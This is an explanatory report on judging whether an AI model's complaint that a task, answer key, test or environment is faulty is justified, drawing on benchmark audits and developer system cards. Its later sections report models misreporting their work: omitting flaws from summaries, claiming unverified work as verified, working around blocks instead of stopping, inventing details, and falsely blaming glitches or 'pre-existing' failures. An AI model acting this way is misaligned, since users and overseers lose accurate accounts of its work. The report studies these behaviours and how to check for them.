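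The higher scores don't independently confirm the revisions, because reviewers used the models' answers as part of their evidence. Experts made the final decisions, but any revision that favoured the models' consensus would also have raised their scores. Still, the separate checks also found faults, including the 16 defective answers that Yeadon and colleagues found among 99 physics questions. These estimates range from 16% to 29%, so the last row of the table above is a better guide to HLE than the first.

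### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. A second mathematician reviewed each problem before release, but a later review of a sample of 35 found two wrong reference answers and six problems with missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then checked the collection, and Epoch AI released a new version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

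Epoch AI doesn't report how many of the AI-assisted flags survived human review, but the final count was higher than the number first flagged, which fits its early view that most of the flags were right. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set. If every error had made the answer key wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 58% on the original version.

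### Coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three software engineers screened each task when OpenAI assembled the collection in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features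 that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Those 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more. Flawed problems usually make up a larger share of a model's failures than of the full set of problems, and that share grows as models improve. Suppose again that 5% of problems are flawed, and that a model never gets credit on those. If it solves half of the sound problems, flawed ones account for about 10% of its failures. If it solves 99% of the sound ones, they account for 84%. A complaint about a broken test is therefore more credible when it comes from a model that rarely fails.

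A pass can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't explicitly requested in the description, but it appeared in the model's trace as a detail from the software's release history. That history was probably in the model's training data, so the pass isn't evidence that the task was fair.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their count 249 were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken. Between 70% and 87% of the filter's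 flags were justified, depending on which review is right.

The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes through. In other cases, a model may guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state.

All these audits cover difficult tests, whose problems were meant to be at the edge of what experts can solve and check. They don't show how often ordinary users' questions are flawed. That rate could be much lower, or it could be higher for hastily typed requests.

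### When the computer fails

A run can fail because of the computer it runs on, even when the task is sound and the tests are fair. Anthropic had this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, traced much of the trouble to memory limits. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the memory recommended for its task, even briefly.

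Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from a strict cap at the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict cap to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a cap.

As resources increased to three times the recommended level, the errors fell, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed were not heading for a correct solution anyway, so an agent that blamed its failure on a crash would usually have been wrong about the cause.

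Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large software packages and run out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. When a model runs out of memory this way, both the limit and its choice of approach contributed to the failure.

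### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, set off an argument about whether the models or the test were at fault. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present.

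Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, their reasoning traces also got shorter, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning skills.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the experiment. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the scoring program counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen added that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no example of a model doing so. The models may just as well have listed illegal moves, since models of that period often tried to answer impossible questions.

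The other main objection was that the solution to a tall tower is too long to write out. The first version of the reply assumed that a model repeated its whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Others pointed out that models wrote the list only once. At Lawsen's corrected figure of ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the limit rules out only towers of 13 or more disks. Most of the models collapsed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens.

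Lawsen corrected the calculation and suggested that models were choosing to stop early, citing one that had cut its list short to save space. Several models could also write a short program that solved the puzzle for 15 disks. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so models could have memorized the program, and Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had intended the paper as a joke. Many readers assumed that the paper's mistakes were Claude's hallucinations, but according to Lawsen, a human who commented on a draft had suggested the false assumption about repeated lists.

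Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, removing towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. They described the larger crossings as a different kind of puzzle and did not say outright that those crossings had been impossible. They also gave evidence that the remaining failures were real. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before they could run out of space. In River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

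Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable versions, and the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four.

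That success is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four can take two pairs across and bring one pair back. Repeating this 98 times before a last trip moves 100 pairs without ever separating an actor from their agent. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where this shortcut doesn't work. It easily solved the versions with a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve.

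| Failure in the original study | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs | The setup: no solution exists with a boat for three |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | At least partly the setup: the list of moves exceeds 64,000 tokens |
| Tower of Hanoi, about eight disks | The models: the list fits easily, and shorter stages didn't prevent the failure |
| River Crossing, three pairs | The models: the puzzle is sound and short, and a later model solved it |

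Even the failures that are the models' own may not amount to a "collapse of reasoning". Lawrence Chan argues in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that the study passed over more mundane explanations. One candidate is a small, steady error rate, which can cause a sharp drop in scores as puzzles get longer. A model that gets 99.5% of its moves right would complete a five-disk tower (31 moves) 86% of the time, an eight-disk tower 28% of the time and a ten-disk tower less than 1% of the time. A steady error rate can't explain everything, though. It would put the first mistake at about the same point with ten disks as with 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12. Nor can a steady error rate explain failures on an 11-move river crossing.

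### When to believe a complaint

A user can judge a complaint by its content as well as by the base rate. A detail should raise trust to the extent that it is more common in justified complaints than in false ones. In the first row of the opening table, a model makes 90 justified complaints and 297 false ones, so 23% are justified. If, for example, 80% of the justified complaints name a specific contradiction that holds up when someone checks it, and 5% of the false ones also seem to pass, then 72 justified complaints and about 15 false ones pass the check. Of those, 83% are justified.

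Yang and Wang provide some evidence that real complaints differ in this way. The 13 models rejected a flawed problem 279 times, and 275 of those replies named the flaw that the researchers had planted. But gpt-oss-120b, which cited only the difficulty of the calculation, rejected more sound problems than flawed ones. Complaints about difficulty reflect the model's limits and give almost no evidence about whether the problem is sound.

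The check has to start from the original question rather than the model's account of it. In the misread rectangle problem, the complaint is specific and its arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by rereading what the question said about the perimeter. If a model instead gives the proof that no rectangle with a perimeter of 20 has an area of 26, a reader can confirm every part of it in a minute without trusting the model.

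Complaints about tests and tools often allow a similar check. If a model complains that a test requires a function called `get_annotation` that the task never mentions, anyone can search the task description for the name. SWE-bench hides the tests while the model works, so the model can make this complaint only after it receives the error message. For a crash, the best evidence comes from removing the supposed cause and running the task again, as Anthropic did with its memory limits. If the agent still fails with ample memory, the crash was real but doesn't explain the failure.

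Other signals are weaker. When several models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth checking. Zhai and colleagues used such disagreements to decide what to re-examine, but they did not treat agreement as proof, since models can share a misreading. A model's stated confidence helps even less. After experts repaired HLE questions with faulty wording, average confidence rose by only 2 to 11 percentage points, so a model can be nearly as sure of its answer to a faulty question as to a sound one.

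## What training runs and everyday use show

Developers and users also see models fail during training and in everyday use, where nobody planted the faults. People usually record these failures because they are striking, so the records can show that a behaviour exists but seldom show how common it is.

### A wrong answer key and "possessed" fingers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes *answer thrashing*, in which the model alternates between two answers during training. In the published example, it is calculating the area S of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12 and multiplies both sides by −2, which gives 24, but then writes 48. It corrects this to 24, then writes 48 again. It first calls this an accident, then writes that a demon has possessed it, and finally blames its "possessed" fingers. The reply to the user derives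 24 in one line and gives the answer as 48 in the next.

The correct area was 24, but Anthropic had trained the model on this problem with an answer key that gave 48. Reward training with that key could teach a model to write 48. Suppose that, under a scheme like DeepSeek-R1's, one of sixteen attempts ends in 48 through a slip and the other fifteen correctly end in 24. The attempt ending in 48 gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each correct attempt gets about −0.26, so the update makes 48 more likely. Anthropic may use a different algorithm, but any method that rewards 48 also pushes the model toward it. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps teaching the model the algebra that leads to 24.

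Anthropic looked for a memorised answer in two ways. It first built an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph linked the written "48" to a feature that promotes writing "48", which was already active in the problem statement, before the model had done any algebra. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. For one token of the problem statement, the oracle's description included "the standard answer is 48".

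The early activity of the "48" feature is better evidence than the oracle's description, which could be plausible but wrong. Both analyses cover a single transcript. Anthropic does not report switching the feature off to see whether the model would then write 24, which would test the cause more directly.

Here the model blames itself even though its derivation is right and the answer key is wrong. In the misread rectangle problem, it did the reverse and blamed a sound question for a fault in its own derivation. The model couldn't see the key, so it couldn't name the real cause. Its explanation is still partly right, because something other than its reasoning was producing the 48. People who keep writing the wrong word often blame their fingers, and the model may have picked up that way of talking from them. Anthropic found that a feature linked to self-deprecating remarks about misspeaking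 or mistyping was active in many thrashing transcripts.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, among other things, so Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it, not only memorised answers. Thrashing is a good reason to check the answer key, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

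Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training. That implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty one. Anthropic saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6.

### Summaries of flawed work

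When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it said the model was "around four times less likely than its predecessor" to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The test that best matches this claim is in the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic took records of coding sessions that had partly failed. In some, tests were still failing or a requested feature was missing, and in others the agent had made a design decision without approval. Anthropic presented each record to the model as its own work, then added a user message asking for a summary. Some messages were neutral and others praised the work, but none asked about problems. The score is the share of summaries that left out the important events.

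Opus 4.8 left them out 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, though the figures give a factor of about 7.5. It says the improvement over Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.7, was almost as large.

The announcement refers to code that the model "has written", but the model being tested had not written the code in these records. Khullar and colleagues found that models can be more lenient towards work they have just produced, so the 3.7% may be too low for real sessions. Anthropic also notes that the records are shorter than many of the sessions in which it sees this behaviour. Models that took the same test can still be compared despite these two problems. Every session contained a failure, so the test doesn't show how often a model reports problems that aren't there.

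A related test shows that models sometimes don't mention flaws they have noticed. Anthropic gave models data with a few broken measurements and, in some cases, existing code that handled them badly, for example by counting them as zero. The most common failure was to notice the questionable code and report the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report a false number on this test. Anthropic describes all of these tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations.

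Most of the improvement appears to have carried over to the next model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of the June 2026 system card, 4.6% of the new model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Mistakes in daily work at Anthropic

That June card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also draws on 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 inside the company. Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. It then grouped the results, chose five examples and gave the size of the group each came from.

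| Failure | Cases in 886 uses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case from the second group, the model told a user that it had verified a rebuilt revenue report "end-to-end", but it had run only static checks, and the report failed as soon as the user ran it. In a case from the first group, the model was monitoring a software release and reported no sign of errors. It had searched for only one error name while about 77,000 errors built up under other names. When it later explained the incident, it included an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release. Checking the timestamps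 would have shown that the release could not have caused that alert.

In both cases the model admitted the mistake plainly, but only after the user or an error message had exposed it. Anthropic describes a similar case with Opus 4.8. A user asked the model to watch several code changes and fix any failures. The model kept reporting that it was doing so, but the helper agents it had started were quitting after one exchange. When the user found a failure it had missed, the model gave this as the reason and admitted that it hadn't consistently followed the warning about this problem in its own notes. Much later, it answered "Honestly — no" when the user asked whether it was really watching the changes.

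The Opus 4.8 examples come from problems that people flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. People have less reason to flag a mistake that the model reports and fixes immediately. The examples therefore show that models can admit a mistake late, but we can't use them to estimate how often models admit one right away.

None of the five groups in the table covers false blame of the setup. It could still have happened, because Anthropic gives sizes only for the groups behind its examples and did not ask about blame in its search prompts.

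Anthropic had another model grade 780 transcripts of Opus 4.8's capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. One transcript contained an apparent case of false blame. Opus 4.8 had written a file that repeated a trivial line of code hundreds of times. It corrected the file but blamed the problem on "an editor glitch", whereas Anthropic classifies the file as gibberish from the model. This case can't be used to estimate how often false blame occurs, because the grader was looking for other behaviour and a researcher reviewed only the five transcripts with the most suspicious scores.

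### Saying nothing about a real obstacle

A model can also fail to report a real problem with the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Newer models aren't always better at pointing out that something is missing. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as a file the user never attached. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing item on 82% of them, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview and 91% for Opus 4.8.

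In another 500 prompts, the user asked for something that required a tool the model didn't have. Mythos 5 avoided making up a result 87% of the time, compared with 85% for Mythos Preview and 95% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly.

In longer tasks, a model may keep trying to work around a fault instead of reporting it. In one case, a command-line tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds such as writing its results as file names, and then repeatedly rewrote an apology for being unable to answer. The tool really was broken, and the first dozen failures were enough to justify telling the user.

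In another run, the model quickly recognised that the algebraic inequality it had to prove was underspecified. After failing to prove it, the model turned to the trivial case in which the free variables are zero, and went over this approach 56 times. It finally presented a wrong proof with confidence. Anthropic published both runs to illustrate internal activity that it associates with emotions such as desperation, so the runs don't show how often a model behaves this way. The company has sometimes used such signals to find and fix badly framed training tasks, so a model's activations can help expose a faulty setup even if its answer doesn't mention the fault.

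### Failing tests that agents call "pre-existing"

Many users of coding agents have the opposite complaint. An agent changes some code, several tests fail, and the agent writes that the failures are "pre-existing" or that something in the environment caused them.

The best-known count comes from a GitHub complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The analysis included a script that searched for phrases suggesting the agent was avoiding work. *Agent Scope Evasion*, a page on the anonymous wiki Knowledge Space, reports 173 matches in 17 days. Of these, 73 were phrases such as "not caused by my changes" and "existing issue", which the wiki calls "ownership dodging".

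The 73 statements come to about four a day, but a phrase search can't distinguish a false excuse from a correct diagnosis. The count would be the same whether all 73 were true because the tests were already failing, or all were false because the agent's own changes had broken them. It also leaves out how many failing tests the agent came across, and how many of those it fixed or accepted as its own fault. Dividing 73 by the 234,760 tool calls doesn't help, because most tool calls don't involve a failing test and the two figures may cover different periods.

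The other reports are anecdotes. In a Hacker News thread where Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to the complaint, one user described a program that interrupts the agent whenever it writes "pre-existing issue", because "it's never pre-existing". On the website AlgoCademy, a user describes a trading system whose win rate collapsed overnight although nobody had changed the code. Claude Code blamed market conditions and advised accepting the new results. The user was right to want more evidence. Some outside cause was likely because the code was unchanged, but it had not been identified.

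Sometimes the tests really are at fault. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, describes a project in which the first wave of failures was unrelated to the code changes under test. The tests relied on shared assumptions, so the failure kept moving from place to place. Meiklejohn estimates the direct waste at about $60 of computing time, plus an evening and roughly two million tokens that agents spent debugging the symptoms. An agent that wrote "not caused by my changes" would have been right, and would have wasted more time and tokens if it had kept trying to repair its own code.

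The Claude Code complaints also involved a fault in the setup. Users had been cancelling subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quoted an AMD executive who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic then traced the reports to three product changes. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March, as Willison (2026) recounts, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive. The third change was to the system prompt. Willison, a programmer, concludes that the models were not to blame. Anthropic's internal tests had missed all three problems, partly because its staff were using different versions of the product.

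Users who thought the model had got worse were therefore often seeing faults in the software around it. These faults may also have inflated the phrase count, but nobody has shown by how much. On Hacker News, a user who claimed to have written the GitHub report objected that the problems persisted at the maximum reasoning setting, which the lower default can't explain.

### Running the same tests on the old code

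There is a simple way to check an agent's claim that a failure is pre-existing:

1. Make a fresh copy of the project as it was before the agent's first edit.
2. Run the same tests on the old and new code, with the same data and software versions.
3. Compare the results test by test, including the error messages.

| Old code | New code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something, or the test expects behaviour that the user asked to change |
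| Fails | Fails with the same error | The failure is pre-existing |
| Fails | Fails with a different error | The old fault is real, but the change may have added another |
| Passes on some runs and fails on others | Also varies | The test is unreliable, so a single comparison means little |

An agent can break a test early in a long session, save its work and later call the failure pre-existing. Comparing the new code only with the last saved version, which already contains the error, would seem to confirm this. In *First run the tests*, Willison recommends running the tests at the start of each session. This shows which tests were failing before the agent changed anything.

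Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Experienced engineers learn which failures to ignore, but agents are rarely told, according to tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026). An agent may make a correct change, see an unrelated flaky test fail and start changing code that was fine, which is another way for a model to blame itself for a fault in the setup.

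Flaky tests can also make the before-and-after check misleading. Suppose a project has 40 flaky tests, and each fails at random on 2% of runs. The chance that a given test passes on the old code and then fails on the new code is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 2%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0196)⁴⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the harmless changes to this project would seem to break something.

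Repeating the failed tests on both versions solves most of this problem, because a test that fails on 2% of runs will almost never fail five times in a row. An intermittent fault that the agent introduced is harder to confirm. If a test fails in none of 20 runs on the old code and three of 20 on the new code, the result doesn't confirm that the change is the cause, because three failures spread at random across the 40 runs would all fall on the new code about 12% of the time.

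Repetition works only if one run can't affect the next. In Meiklejohn's project, some reruns passed only because rerunning had put the tests back into one of the few states in which they worked. Each run should start from a clean copy, including any database. A clean copy also removes changes the agent made outside the code, such as installing a different version of a package, which would otherwise affect both sets of results.

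If no existing test covers the fault, someone has to write one. In another post, *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes asking Claude to write a failing test before trying to fix a bug. Claude instead tends to read the report, form a theory about the cause and start editing. Without the test, Claude has nothing to run on the old code to check its theory, so a wrong one can survive several rounds of edits.

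Even when an agent is right that a failure is pre-existing, whether it should fix the failure is a separate question. One Hacker News user wanted all the tests to pass, whoever had broken them, and was frustrated at having to keep reminding the agent. That is a disagreement about the scope of the task, but the phrase count would include it along with false excuses.

Anyone with the session logs and the project's version history could apply the check to the 73 phrases and count the false complaints. To learn whether the agent tends to blame the setup unfairly, they would also need to check the failing tests that it accepted as its own fault or didn't mention. Twenty false complaints would suggest a strong tendency if the agent had broken 25 tests, but a weak one if it had broken 2,000 and admitted to the rest.
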